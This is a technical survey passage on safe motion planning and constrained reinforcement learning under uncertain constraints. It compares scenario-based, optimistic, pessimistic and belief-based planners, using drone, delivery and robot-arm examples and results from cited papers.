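The bound also doesn't help a designer find out why a policy fails. Oura and Ito (2025), in *Probability-Raising Causality for Uncertain Parametric Markov Decision Processes with PAC Guarantees*, use sampled environments to look for states that make failure more likely. In each environment, they check whether reaching the state raises the probability of failure under every policy that can reach it. If a given state passes this check in all 200 of 200 sampled environments, it does so in at least 96.6% of all environments, with 99.9% confidence (β in their notation). A designer could then reroute the policy around such states, but would have to certify the new policy.

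### What held-out certification costs

The main drawback is that certification requires environments that the policy cannot learn from. At 99.99% confidence and with exact measurements, certifying a risk of 3% takes about 300 of these held-out environments, a risk of 1% takes 917, and a risk of 0.1% takes 9,206. If each environment is a day's weather, 300 of them require most of a year of test flights, in addition to the training flights. A simulator avoids the wait, but the guarantee then applies to the simulator's distribution of environments.

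Sampling more trajectories in the same environments raises the promised level towards the true worst performance, but it doesn't change the bound on the risk. Sampling more environments reduces that bound, but it also tends to lower the promised level, because the worst result from 900 environments is usually worse than the worst from 300.

Earlier work on temporal-logic planning avoided a separate test, but it had to restrict the policy and use many samples. Temporal logic is a formal language for tasks such as "reach the goal and never touch the truck". Sessa, Frick and colleagues (2018), in *From Uncertainty Data to Robust Policies for Temporal Logic Planning*, computed policies for a car that adjusts its acceleration as it watches an oncoming truck turn across its path. Such tasks involve either-or choices, so the number of support scenarios again has no limit in advance. Sessa and colleagues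 made a guarantee possible by restricting how those choices can depend on the truck's movements, but the sample size then depends on the number of parameters in the policy. To keep the risk of violating the task below 5% with β = 0.001, they needed 5,454 sampled truck trajectories, and computing each policy took about an hour.

Testing a finished policy at the same ε and β would take only 135 new trajectories, provided that the car avoided the truck in all of them. A held-out test of a yes-or-no requirement can fail, and the designer then has to collect new data. Sessa and colleagues' guarantee holds for whatever policy their program returns, without such a test.

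## Why do violations accumulate when a planner avoids only known hazards?

Held-out tests certify a finished policy, but many policies learn about their constraints while they operate. An optimistic policy avoids only the states that its data have shown to be unsafe. Each violation therefore rules out one unsafe plan, and the policy moves on to the next-best plan under its objective, which is often almost as unsafe.

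### A drone that learns by colliding

Suppose the drone must cross the same obstacle many times, starting with the same uniform belief about the obstacle's height as before. It has no sensor, so each crossing shows only whether its altitude was high enough. An optimistic drone starts at altitude 0 and climbs 5 centimetres after each collision. If the obstacle is 0.62 metres tall, the drone collides 13 times, at 0, 0.05, 0.10 and so on up to 0.60 metres, and then crosses safely at 0.65. The number of collisions is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 20, so the average is 10.5.

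A second drone flies at the highest of 20 heights sampled from its belief. After each collision, it updates the belief and draws 20 new heights. Each plan has an average collision risk of 1/21, no matter how wide the range of possible heights still is, so the average number of collisions is 1/21 + 1/21² + 1/21³ + …, which is 0.05.

The sampling drone's drawback is that it flies higher, settling at 0.957 metres on average compared with 0.525 metres for the optimistic drone. Over 1,000 later crossings, the optimistic drone's altitudes add up to about 430 metres less. That makes up for its extra collisions only if the penalty for each one is less than about 41 metres of altitude.

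If every crossing involves a new obstacle with its own independent height, earlier collisions no longer help the drones avoid later ones. Each drone's expected number of collisions then grows in proportion to the number of obstacles. Over 1,000 obstacles, the optimistic drone would collide 10,500 times on average and the sampling drone 50 times.

### Why each collision teaches so little

When a plan with risk V violates the constraint, the planner can rule out the values of θ under which that plan would have been safe. Those values have probability 1 − V, so a violation by a very risky plan rules out little. The optimistic drone's first flight, at altitude 0, is certain to collide, so the collision rules out nothing. Its second flight has a risk of 95%, so a collision removes only 5% of the belief. The sampling drone rarely collides, but when it does, the collision removes about 91% of the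 belief on average.

The optimistic drone keeps choosing risky plans because, after each collision, the remaining altitude that ranks best under its objective is the one just above where it collided. With altitude steps of 1 centimetre instead of 5, it collides 50.5 times on average, and this average grows without limit as the steps shrink.

A drone can find a low altitude with fewer collisions than the optimistic drone has. If it flies at the middle of the remaining range for five crossings, it determines the height to within about 3 centimetres and collides 2.5 times on average. If it then flies at the top of the remaining range, its average altitude is 0.516 metres, slightly lower than the optimistic drone's.

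Ignoring the correlation between nearby states leads to more collisions. Suppose the obstacle is a level wall that the drone can cross in any of ten equally good lanes. If the planner knows that the wall has the same height throughout, a collision in one lane rules out that altitude in all ten, and the optimistic drone still averages 10.5 collisions. If the planner treats the lanes as unrelated, the drone tries altitude 0 in every lane before it climbs to 5 centimetres, and it averages 105. The belief that Chou and colleagues use avoids this problem when its assumptions hold, because θ describes the edges of boxes, so evidence about one edge changes the belief about many states at once.

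### Treating unknown space as free

Robots that navigate without a map often treat all the space they have not yet observed as free. Janson, Hu and Pavone (2018) explain in *Safe Motion Planning in Unknown Environments* that even a robot that replans as soon as it sees an obstacle may see it too late to stop, if its stopping distance is longer than its sensor range. One of their simulated vehicles had a top speed of 9 metres per second and could brake at 1 metre per second squared, so it needed 40.5 metres to stop from that speed. With a sensor range of 10 metres, it would hit a wall at about 7.8 metres per second. To stop in time, it would have to stay below about 4.5 metres per second.

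Janson and colleagues keep the optimistic guess but remove its danger. Their planner chooses a route as if unobserved space were free, but it rejects any action that would lead to an inevitable collision state if that space were solid. In such a state, the robot will hit something whatever it does next. The guess therefore affects where the robot heads, but the robot stays slow enough to stop within the space it has seen. A wrong guess delays the robot but never causes a collision, provided that the obstacles don't move and that the robot's motion and sensing are free of error.

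The planner also makes some use of correlation, assuming that a visible wall that continues out of view extends up to 12.5 centimetres further. In simulated hallways, the robot matched the travel times of an earlier method that weighed speed against a learned probability of collision. The earlier method would have had to accept a collision probability of roughly 5% to reach those times.

*Look before you sweep* (2019) uses a simpler rule for robots that can stop and reverse along their path. The planner assumes the obstacles on its map are the only ones, but the robot moves only into space it has already seen to be free.

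Treating unknown space as free is harmless when the robot can see a hazard in time to stop and the space it has seen stays free. Either condition can fail. *FLAP* points out that a drone that climbs quickly may enter space above its sensor's field of view, even if it turns to face its direction of travel. *DYNUS* (2025) considers moving obstacles, which can enter space the robot had recorded as free and make even a backup route through it unsafe.

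*An Open-Source System for Vision-Based Micro-Aerial Vehicle Mapping, Planning, and Flight* (2018) reports that relying on frequent replanning alone works well in open areas but becomes less safe as obstacles get denser or the field of view gets narrower. The system it describes always plans to stop in known free space. However, treating all unknown space as occupied can leave the drone unable to move, because a camera with a narrow field of view may never see a free space wide enough for the drone's body. The system therefore marks a small sphere around the drone as free.

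Some planners prepare two trajectories at once. According to *DYNUS*, *FASTER* (2020) plans a trajectory into unknown space for speed but commits only to one known to be safe. In *Safety-assured high-speed navigation for MAVs*, Ren, Zhu and colleagues (2025) use a similar pair on a small drone that flew at over 20 metres per second.

An obstacle sensor does not help with every constraint. In the quadrotor problem of Chou and colleagues, one entry of θ was a limit on control effort, which no camera can detect. A robot that can discover a limit only by exceeding it is in the same position as the drone without a sensor.

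### Learning under constraints with noisy feedback

Reinforcement learning deals with a harder version of this problem, in which the result of each attempt is also partly random. The standard model is a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which is an MDP with a cost for each action as well as a reward, and a limit α on the expected total cost per episode. An episode is one attempt at the task, lasting H steps. If R(π) and C(π) are the expected total reward and cost of a policy π, the problem is to

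maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ α.

The learner does not know the transition probabilities, and usually does not know the rewards or costs either. Before each episode t it chooses a policy π_t, using what it observed in earlier episodes. Over T episodes, its cumulative violation is

Σ max(0, C(π_t) − α), summed over t = 1, …, T.

The constraint applies to an average. A policy can satisfy it and still incur a high cost in some episodes.

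For example, suppose a delivery drone may cause at most 0.1 complaints per flight on average. Its fast route causes a complaint on 20% of flights and its slow route causes none. The best permitted policy chooses the fast route with probability one half on each flight. The slow route's complaint rate is known in advance, but the drone has to estimate the fast route's rate.

Suppose the drone has made 100 fast flights and 20 of them caused complaints. Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95% confidence interval (a range that contains the true rate with 95% probability) from about 0.064 to 0.336. After 10,000 fast flights, the interval is ten times narrower. An optimistic learner uses the lower end of the interval as its cost estimate, and a pessimistic learner uses the upper end.

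| Fast flights so far | Optimistic share of fast flights | Optimistic true cost | Pessimistic share of fast flights | Pessimistic true cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% | 0.200 | 30% | 0.060 |
| 10,000 | 54% | 0.107 | 47% | 0.094 |

After 100 fast flights, the optimistic drone calculates that it can always take the fast route, and it causes twice the permitted number of complaints. After 10,000, it is still slightly over the limit. The best policy is exactly at the limit, so even a small underestimate of complaints leads to a violation. The pessimistic drone stays under the limit, but it takes the slow route more often than necessary.

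### The case for optimism

*Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta, 2020) gave the first algorithms for unknown CMDPs in which both the loss of performance and the cumulative violation grow more slowly than the number of episodes. The main algorithm, OptCMDP, keeps an average and a confidence interval for each cost and transition probability at every state, action and time step. Before each episode, it sets every cost to the lower end of its interval. It then solves a linear program to find the best policy under the most favourable transition probabilities within their intervals. It runs this policy for one episode and updates its averages.

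Optimism ensures that this search has a solution as long as the intervals contain the true values. In that case, the optimistic estimate of the constrained quantity under the best permitted policy is no higher than its true value, so that policy satisfies the optimistic constraint. The learner needs to know that a safe policy exists, but not which policy is safe. A pessimistic learner can fail at this first step because every policy may look unsafe while the intervals are wide, just as a planner may find no robust plan.

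Optimism also favours actions that the learner has rarely tried, because their wide intervals give them low optimistic costs. Trying one narrows its interval, so the learner then either keeps a good action or stops overrating a bad one.

### Why the total grows with the square root of T

After t episodes, the confidence intervals are typically about 1/√t wide, and the optimistic policy can exceed the limit by a similar amount. The table below shows what happens if the violation in episode t is exactly 1/√t.

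| Episodes T | Total violation | Average per episode |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 18.6 | 0.186 |
| 10,000 | 198.5 | 0.020 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,998.5 | 0.002 |

The total is close to 2√T. When the number of episodes grows a hundredfold, the average falls about tenfold and the total grows about tenfold. A falling average shows that the learner is improving, but anyone harmed by the violations may care more about the total.

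The total violation grows at the same rate when the learner has to choose one route or the other and cannot mix them. If a route exceeds the limit by Δ, the learner needs about 1/Δ² trials to detect the excess, and by then the total violation is about 1/Δ. An excess of 0.1 takes about 100 trials to detect and causes a total violation of 10, while an excess of 0.01 takes about 10,000 trials and causes a total of 100. Over 10,000 episodes, an excess of 0.01 is roughly the worst case, because an excess of 0.001 would go undetected but add up to only 10. Over T episodes, the total violation is largest, at about √T, when the excess is about 1/√T.

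For OptCMDP, Efroni and colleagues prove that, with a probability the designer chooses, the cumulative violation is at most of order

√(S·M·H⁴·T),

plus a term that doesn't grow with T. Here S is the number of states and M is the largest number of states that one action can lead to. The same bound applies to the loss of performance relative to the best permitted policy. Both statements leave out constant and logarithmic factors.

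The theorem gives an upper limit on how fast the total violation can grow, and the actual violation may be much smaller. With ten states, ten possible next states and ten steps, the bound is 1,000√T. Since costs are at most 1 per step, no episode can exceed its limit by more than 10, so the total over T episodes can't exceed 10T anyway. The theorem's bound is lower than that only after about 10,000 episodes. The bound depends on the number of states because the algorithm estimates each state separately, much as the drone in the ten-lane example treats each lane as unrelated to the others.

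### When safe episodes cancel unsafe ones

Some theorems use a weaker measure of violation that adds up C(π_t) − α over all episodes, so episodes under the limit α offset those that exceed it. Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimistic Algorithm for online CMDPS with Anytime Adversarial Constraints*, illustrate the problem with a learner whose policies exceed the limit by 1 in half of its T episodes and stay below it by 1 in the other half. The weaker measure gives a total of zero, while the stricter measure, which adds up only the violations, gives T/2.

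This can easily happen with Lagrangian or primal-dual methods, a common family of algorithms. They multiply the cost by a weight, subtract the result from the reward, and look for the policy that maximizes the difference. The weight rises after an episode that exceeds the limit and falls after one that stays below it. For the delivery drone, any given weight makes either the fast or the slow route better, so a simple version of the method alternates between the two. Its signed total stays near zero, but it exceeds the limit by 0.1 in every second episode, so the stricter measure reaches 500 after 10,000 episodes.

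Whether the cancellation matters depends on the purpose of the limit. If the limit is a shared budget, the alternating drone is as good as one that tosses a coin before each flight, because both cause the same number of complaints in the long run. But if each episode takes place in a different town, residents under the fast route don't benefit from quieter flights over other towns.

Efroni and colleagues prove the stricter kind of bound for their two algorithms based on linear programming, but only the weaker kind for their two price-based ones. They believe that this reflects a real limitation of the theory of such methods. The price-based algorithms remain attractive because they need less computation, and many practical methods work in the same way. (The comparison table of Zhu and colleagues credits the 2020 work with only the weaker measure, which overlooks the linear-programming results.)

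Zhu and colleagues obtain a bound of order √T on the stricter measure with an algorithm that penalizes violations. The penalty depends on a running total that increases after each violation and never decreases, so safe episodes don't offset earlier violations. The guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses new costs for every episode, and it doesn't require a policy that stays below the limit by some margin. In the adversarial case, though, the learner must find out after each episode what every action would have cost. The delivery drone would need to know how many complaints it would have caused on the route it didn't take. The benchmark is the best policy that meets the limit in every episode, so the guarantee is meaningful only if such a policy exists.

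### When the limit itself is unknown

Zuo and He (2025), in *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment*, study a learner that must also estimate the threshold α. One of their examples is a self-driving car in a country with unfamiliar traffic laws. They write the constraint as a safety score that must be at least α, so a higher threshold is stricter. Their algorithm, SPOT, estimates the threshold from recent episodes, using a window that grows as learning continues. The optimistic version of SPOT subtracts the confidence interval's width from this estimate, and the pessimistic version adds it.

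For both versions, the loss of reward and the constraint violation provably grow no faster than about √T, with high probability. Each proof assumes that some policy satisfies that version's thresholds with room to spare, which is a stronger assumption for the pessimistic version because its thresholds are higher. The violation bounds use the weaker measure, in which safe episodes can cancel unsafe ones.

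SPOT can still violate constraints when it is pessimistic about the threshold, because it uses optimistic estimates of the rewards, safety scores and transitions. Zuo and He conclude that pessimistic thresholds reduce violations but also reduce reward. This is plausible, since a stricter threshold leaves fewer policies to choose from, but their theorems don't establish it. The theorems give only upper bounds on the violation, and the pessimistic bound is not always lower than the optimistic one. With m constraints, one term in the pessimistic bound grows in proportion to m, while the matching term in the optimistic bound grows with √m.

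Zuo and He also suggest blending the two thresholds, with a single setting that controls the mix, but their theorems cover only each threshold on its own.

### The case for pessimism

A pessimistic learner can avoid violations from the first episode if it starts with a policy that stays below the limit. The delivery drone's slow route is such a policy because it causes no complaints. Before the drone has any data on the fast route, it must allow for a complaint on every fast flight, so it can take that route at most 10% of the time. Data from those flights narrow the interval, and the permitted share rises.

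Slack is the gap between the safe policy's cost and the limit. If the slow route caused 0.09 complaints per flight, the slack would be only 0.01, and the drone could at first take the fast route on only 1.1% of flights. With no slack, the drone could never try the fast route, so it would learn nothing about it.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, turn this idea into an algorithm that is pessimistic about costs and optimistic about rewards. It repeats the known safe policy until the pessimistic estimate of that policy's cost exceeds the true cost by less than half the slack, which is the gap between the true cost and the limit. It then picks the policy with the highest optimistic reward among those whose pessimistic cost is within the limit. With high probability, no episode's policy exceeds the limit, and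 the loss of reward still grows as √T. The main term in the bound on that loss is inversely proportional to the slack.

They also consider a learner that doesn't know a safe policy but knows that one exists and what its cost is. Their algorithm uses optimistic costs but tightens the limit by a margin that shrinks over time. The cumulative violation then stays below a constant, however many episodes follow. However, this measure allows later episodes below the limit to cancel earlier violations. The constant can also be very large. For ten states, four actions, ten steps and a slack of 1, its main term is about 400 million before constant and logarithmic factors. Even at the maximum violation of 10 per episode, the total would take 40 million episodes to get that high.

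### What it costs to avoid every violation

Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, work out how much reward a learner must give up if its policy has to meet the limit in every episode. The rewards can change arbitrarily between episodes, but the costs come from a fixed distribution. The learner starts with a safe policy whose cost is known to be at most c₀. When it wants to try a policy with a pessimistic cost w above the limit, it runs the safe policy with probability

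λ = (w − α)/(w − c₀)

and the new policy otherwise. This keeps the expected cost within the limit, so the learner can collect data on a policy before it knows whether that policy is safe. With w = 1, α = 0.1 and c₀ = 0.09, λ is 98.9%, which leaves the 1.1% in the delivery example.

The known policy may have much less slack than the safest policy available. Suppose the delivery drone starts with the route that causes 0.09 complaints per flight, while an untested third route causes none. The starting slack d is 0.01, and the largest possible slack ρ is 0.1. Zuo and Stradi's algorithm first uses this small starting slack to search for a policy with more slack. In about 1/(dρ) episodes, it finds a policy with at least half the largest possible slack, which it then uses as its fallback.

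The total reward lost is of order √T/ρ + 1/(dρ), compared with √T/d if the learner keeps its original fallback. For the delivery drone over a million episodes, these are 11,000 and 100,000, ignoring other factors. Zuo and Stradi also prove that no algorithm that always meets the limit can improve how the first expression depends on T, d and ρ, apart from logarithmic factors.

Without a safe policy to start from, a learner has to accept some violations, but they need not keep growing. Zuo and Stradi cite a 2025 algorithm that searches for a safe policy first. Its cumulative violation, on the stricter measure, is at most of order 1/ρ⁴, up to logarithmic factors in T.

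Some results guarantee zero violation only after training. In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, Liu, Li and Yang (2026) study how many episodes a learner needs to return a policy within ε of the best. If the returned policy may exceed the limit by up to ε, about SAH³/ε² episodes are enough, where A is the number of actions. If it must not exceed the limit at all, the number rises to about SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²), where ζ is the largest slack that any policy achieves. With ten states, four actions, ten steps, ε = 0.1 and ζ = 1, the two counts are 4 million and 400 million episodes before logarithmic factors. The learner can still violate the constraint during those episodes.

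These theorems mostly concern problems with few enough states to list. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita et al., 2026) extends the idea of starting from a safe policy to the neural networks that control robots. Its method changes the policy in small steps, each limited so that the estimated constraint continues to hold. If the first policy is safe, then with high probability the violation during training never exceeds a margin that depends on the bias and sampling error of the estimates. If the first policy is unsafe, the violation shrinks towards that margin.

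Reducing the margin takes many trial runs. For a limit on the probability of collision, the formula from Mestres and colleagues requires about 300,000 runs per update to keep the sampling error in the estimated constraint within one percentage point, with a one in a million chance per update of exceeding that error. The formula also sets a sampling requirement for estimating the direction of each step, which grows with the number of parameters in the network. Mestres and colleagues used a practical version of the method to train policies for a humanoid robot and a small drone, and they acknowledge that this version does not meet all the assumptions of their theorems.

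## How did sampling, optimistic and belief-based planners compare in tests?

In 2020, Chou and colleagues compared all three kinds of planner on a simulated quadrotor with an unknown payload and an obstacle of unknown extent. Their own planner, which optimises over the whole belief about θ, averaged 0.54 constraint violations on the way to the goal. A planner that enforced sampled constraints averaged 1.30, and an optimistic planner averaged 9.10. The optimistic planner's high count is consistent with the drone that learns by colliding. The sampling planner used an unusual rule to decide how many constraints to draw, which weakens the evidence against sampling from the difference between 0.54 and 1.30.

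### Working out which constraints are possible

The method starts from demonstrations, which are recordings of someone who knows the constraint completing a similar task almost optimally. If the recorded path makes a detour that no known constraint requires, an unknown constraint must have blocked the shorter path.

Chou and colleagues make this precise with the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, equations and inequalities that a locally optimal solution of a constrained problem normally satisfies. A value of θ remains possible only if the demonstration satisfies these conditions under that value. Suppose a pilot who knows the obstacle's height and prefers to fly low takes the drone across at 0.62 metres. The obstacle must then be 0.62 metres high. If a known rule forbids flying below 0.8 metres and the pilot flies at exactly 0.8, the obstacle could be any height up to 0.8 metres, so the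 demonstration reveals much less.

To find every possible θ, the method assumes that the unsafe region is a union of axis-aligned boxes, with θ listing the positions of their faces. Chou and colleagues prove that the set of possible θ is then also a union of boxes, in a space with one dimension for each entry of θ. Their algorithm finds the largest box in which every θ explains the demonstrations, removes it, and repeats on what is left. For constraints of this shape, it finishes in finitely many steps, and the boxes it finds cover every possible θ.

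The belief is then uniform over this set, because the prior is uniform and the demonstrator is assumed to have been equally likely to choose the recorded path under every θ that explains it. Chou and colleagues also tried a prior that gives larger obstacles more probability, which produced more cautious paths. The results reported here all use the uniform belief.

### Covering as much of the belief as possible

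The planner chooses a plan and a set of boxes in θ-space at the same time. The plan must satisfy the constraint for every θ in every chosen box, and the boxes must not overlap or extend beyond the possible values. Because the belief is uniform, volume translates directly into probability:

Pr(plan is safe) ≥ (total volume of the chosen boxes) / (volume of all possible θ).

Suppose an obstacle's height lies between 1 and 3 metres and its width between 2 and 4 metres, while its base and left edge are known. A path that clears an obstacle 2.5 metres tall and 4 metres wide also clears every smaller one. Checking that one obstacle therefore covers infinitely many values of θ, which together have 75% of the probability under the belief. The planner draws no sample, so its guarantee needs no confidence parameter β. The true probability of safety can be higher than the bound, because the plan may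 also be safe for values of θ outside the chosen boxes.

To save time, Chou and colleagues add the boxes one at a time instead of optimising them all together, so the search may find a good plan but isn't guaranteed to find the safest one.

The planner has two versions. One minimises violations by choosing the plan most likely to be safe. The other minimises the plan's cost divided by its probability of being safe. This ratio would be the expected total cost if the planner could repeat the plan, with the same chance of success each time, until it worked. For example, this version would choose a route that costs 2 and is 95% likely to be safe (a ratio of about 2.1) over one that costs 1 and is 40% likely to be safe (a ratio of 2.5).

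After a violation, the planner updates its belief and plans again. It can prepare these new plans in advance, since a violation can occur only where the current plan enters a possibly unsafe state.

This policy looks for the best next plan, which isn't always the best one to start with. Suppose plan B is safe under half of the belief and plan C under the other half. Plan A is safe under 52% of the belief, 26 percentage points from each half. The policy tries A first. If A fails, B and C are equally likely to be safe, so the expected number of violations is 0.48 + 0.24 = 0.72. Starting with B gives only 0.5, because if B fails, C must be safe. Chou and colleagues justify their approach by citing earlier bounds on how much worse such step-by-step choices can be than the best sequence.

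### The quadrotor test

The quadrotor had seven unknown parameters. After a single demonstration, it was still uncertain about the obstacle's extent along one axis and the limit on squared control effort, which lay between 97.85 and 100. It could detect a violation only by committing it, using a bump sensor for the obstacle and a torque sensor for the effort limit.

Each plan had 30 time steps to reach the goal, which was too few for any plan to satisfy every possible constraint. The belief-based planner's first plan flew over every possible obstacle but exceeded some of the possible effort limits. Its contingency plans used less effort and accepted some risk of hitting the obstacle.

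The optimistic planner avoided only the guaranteed-unsafe states, with a buffer of 0.5 in the uncertain directions. Chou and colleagues drew the true constraints uniformly from the belief and counted the violations. The belief-based planner averaged 0.54 ± 0.94 violations, the sampling planner 1.30 ± 1.36 and the optimistic planner 9.10 ± 4.65, where ± gives the standard deviation across the true constraints.

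In one illustrated run, the belief-based planner committed 1 violation, the sampling planner 6 and the optimistic planner 25. In the other, they committed 0, 4 and 15. These runs exaggerate the typical differences. In the first, the sampling planner's count was about 3.5 standard deviations above its average, and the optimistic planner's was about 3.4 above its own.

The belief-based planner's average can be checked against the coverage of its successive plans:

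| Violations so far | Share of the remaining belief that the next plan covers | Probability of finishing with exactly this many violations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.10% | 69.1% |
| 1 | 54.90% | 17.0% |
| 2 | 56.33% | 7.9% |
| 3 | 73.91% | 4.5% |
| 4 | 98.00% | 1.6% |

Each probability in the last column is the chance that all the earlier plans fail and the next one succeeds. For two violations, it is 0.3090 × 0.4510 × 0.5633, or 7.9%. The expected number of violations is about 0.52, with a standard deviation of 0.93, close to the reported 0.54 ± 0.94. A histogram from 500,000 simulated runs also closely matched the calculated probabilities.

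In Chou and colleagues' formula for four violations, the product of failure probabilities mistakenly starts at index 1 instead of 0, so it omits the failure of the first plan. As printed, the formula gives 5.0% instead of 1.6%, and the five probabilities add up to more than 100%.

The example runs are also consistent with the coverage figures. The first plan clears every possible obstacle, so it can fail only by exceeding the effort limit. If that limit is uniformly distributed between 97.85 and 100, a coverage of 69.1% corresponds to a peak squared effort of about 98.51. The plan failed in the run where the true limit was 98.27 and succeeded in the run where it was 98.55.

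This agreement shows that the planner computes probabilities correctly for its belief. Because the true constraints came from that same belief, the test doesn't show how the planner would perform with an incorrect belief.

### Why the sampling planner did worse

The sampling planner in this test drew one constraint at a time, added it to the problem and solved again, until no plan could satisfy all the constraints drawn. It then used the last plan it had found, which necessarily violated the constraint that ended the search. The planners in scenario theory instead use a preset sample size N.

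Under this rule, the planner for the drone with the 0.8-metre ceiling draws an average of four heights before one exceeds 0.8 metres. The drone then flies at the highest of the earlier heights, or at ground level if there are none. Its average altitude is about 0.48 metres, and its average risk is about 52%. A planner that optimises over the belief chooses 0.8 metres, with a risk of 20%.

A different sampling rule would nearly close this gap. If the planner draws 100 heights and clears as many of them as the ceiling allows, it flies at about 0.79 metres on average, with a risk of about 21%. In this example, the sampling planner does badly because it stops at the first conflict, not because it uses samples.

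Chou and colleagues describe a more tolerant planner, Minimum Constraint Removal (MCR), which takes a finite set of sampled constraints and searches for the path that violates the fewest of them. In a small problem with a curved constraint, its path violated one of 100 sampled constraints. They didn't include MCR in the quadrotor comparison, where it would have shown how much of the belief-based planner's advantage came from optimising over the whole belief.

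The planners also had different objectives. The sampling planner minimised the cost of the flight subject to the sampled constraints, while the belief-based planner maximised the probability of safety. Comparing them only on violations therefore favours the belief-based planner.

A preset sample size would not have produced a useful guarantee here either. The safest plan that the belief-based planner found covered 69.1% of the belief, so it would have only about a 0.06% chance of satisfying all 20 sampled constraints. Other plans might satisfy a particular sample, but if 69.1% is close to the best possible coverage, no single plan has a risk anywhere near 5%. In such a problem, a planner needs to choose among risky plans and recover when one fails, and scenario bounds for a single plan don't address recovery.

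Chou and colleagues cite *A scenario approach for non-convex control design* (2014) for the sampling approach, but their planner had no preset sample size, so their test did not check the convex or non-convex scenario bounds. A robust plan typically doesn't exist in Berger and Jungers' obstacle problem either, but their planner fixes its sample size before drawing samples.

*Scenario MPC with STL Specifications and Pareto-Based Feasibility Repair* (2026) handles infeasibility differently, combining a scenario planner with a procedure for repairing problems that have no solution. If a plan satisfies the sampled constraints, the planner tests it on separate validation samples to certify it. If the plan fails that test, the planner cannot certify it, although its true risk may still be below the limit.

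### The arm and the maze

Chou and colleagues' two other main tests measured cost instead of violations and did not include the planner that enforces every sampled constraint. The table shows all three tests. Lower values are better in each, but the units differ.

| Test | Measure | Belief-based planner | Other planners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor with payload | Average violations | 0.54 | Sampling: 1.30; optimistic: 9.10 |
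| Robot arm at a shelf | Total joint movement, in radians | 8.19 | No demonstrations or box model: 18.24; optimistic: 143.31 |
| Quadrotor in a maze | Total squared control effort | 1.28 | Guaranteed-safe: 6.29; optimistic: 5.51 |

In the arm test, a robot arm with seven joints had to move from below a shelf to above it. Two demonstrations partly revealed the shelf. The arm could detect a collision but not its exact location, because a torque sensor only shows that the contact is somewhere further along the arm.

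This problem was too complex for the planner that optimises over boxes of θ. Chou and colleagues instead used a graph of 5,000 arm positions and sampled 100 constraints from the belief to estimate the probability that each movement between positions was safe. The planner then searched for a short path while penalising risky movements. This belief-based planner therefore also used sampling, but to estimate probabilities rather than to enforce every sampled constraint.

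The approximation loses the guarantee, and Chou and colleagues acknowledge that a plan from either of their sampled methods may fail to meet the chance constraint, depending on which constraints the planner draws. The graph method also penalises each movement separately, as if the risks were independent, so it can overstate the risk of a path whose movements are all unsafe under the same values of θ.

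During the test, the arm hit a box that was not in its model. No single box was consistent with both the demonstrations and the collision, so the method added a second box to the constraint, increasing θ from six entries to twelve. It then updated the belief and reached the goal without another collision. This was the only main test in which the initial belief was wrong, and the method recovered because the collision contradicted the model. A wrong belief that stayed consistent with the data would not trigger this correction.

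The other two planners had less information because they did not receive the demonstrations. One used collision hypothesis sets. Each set records all the small cells of space that could explain a collision, at least one of which must contain an obstacle. This planner moved the arm through 18.24 radians. The optimistic planner assumed that every movement was safe and, after a collision, ruled out only the movement it had just tried. It therefore kept trying similar movements into the same shelf and moved the arm through 143.31 radians.

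Comparing these two is informative because neither had demonstrations. Using a collision to update the risk of other movements came with a nearly eightfold reduction in cost. Adding the demonstrations and the box model reduced the cost by a further factor of 2.2. Both figures come from one task, with no measure of their variability. In a separate run with imperfect demonstrations that people recorded in virtual reality, the belief-based planner's cost was 7.78 radians.

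In the maze test, a quadrotor carrying a laser scanner with a range of 2 metres had to fly past several known obstacles and five uncertain ones. Five demonstrations showed that the uncertain obstacles existed but revealed little about their size, which left 30 unknown parameters. The belief-based planner avoided any path on which the quadrotor might detect an obstacle too late to brake, so uncertainty could cause detours but not collisions.

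Its first plan avoided a gap that one demonstration suggested was blocked, and cut through another region where an obstacle was unlikely. It also prepared contingency plans in case that passage was partly or fully blocked. Its average cost was 1.28 ± 0.27 over true mazes drawn from the belief.

The optimistic planner followed the approach of Janson and colleagues, heading for intermediate goals at the edge of unknown space. It explored the gap that was probably blocked and had to turn back, for an average cost of 5.51 ± 1.65. The guaranteed-safe planner avoided every possible obstacle and always flew the same path, at a slightly higher cost of 6.29. Part of the belief-based planner's advantage again came from using what the demonstrations implied about the gap, which the optimistic planner ignored.

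### Computation time

The cost of maintaining a belief over all possible constraints varied greatly between problems:

| Test | Finding the possible constraints | Planning |
|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor with payload | 3.3 seconds | 1.1 seconds |
| Robot arm | 20 minutes | 5 to 20 minutes |
| Quadrotor maze | 1 second | 1 minute |
| Small problem with a curved constraint | 30 minutes | 30 seconds |

The time needed to update the belief depended more on the kind of evidence than on the amount. In the maze, an update with a laser scan of 30,000 points took 1.4 seconds, because the scan shows whether each point is safe. In the arm test, an update with a single contact took 30 minutes. The method represented the contact by 300 points, at least one of which was in collision, and the solver had to account for which ones might be.

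Preparing contingency plans in advance removes some of this delay, but only if the robot meets no obstacles outside its model. Chou and colleagues estimate that storing the space each arm movement passes through would reduce the arm's planning time to about 15 seconds. The number of boxes is a more basic limit. *Gaussian Process Constraint Learning for Scalable Chance-Constrained Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (Chou, Wang and Berenson, 2021) reports that the earlier method's computation grows exponentially with the number of boxes, and replaces the boxes with a smooth statistical model of the constraint.

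### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Later studies have tested parts of this comparison on more problems. In *A Contact-Driven Framework for Manipulating in the Blind*, Saleem, Yuan and Likhachev (2025) simulated an arm that had to reach a valve behind pipes or an object on a cluttered shelf by touch alone. After each collision, the arm backed off, updated its information and planned again. A trial failed if the arm needed more than 20 attempts or the planner found no path within five seconds.

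| Planner | Pipes: success rate | Pipes: average attempts | Shelf: success rate | Shelf: average attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes empty space and penalises actions similar to those that failed | 57% | 13.1 | 33% | 13.9 |
| Collision hypothesis sets | 83% | 11.2 | 52% | 10.7 |
| Collision hypothesis sets with predicted obstacles | 100% | 5.8 | 94% | 4.2 |

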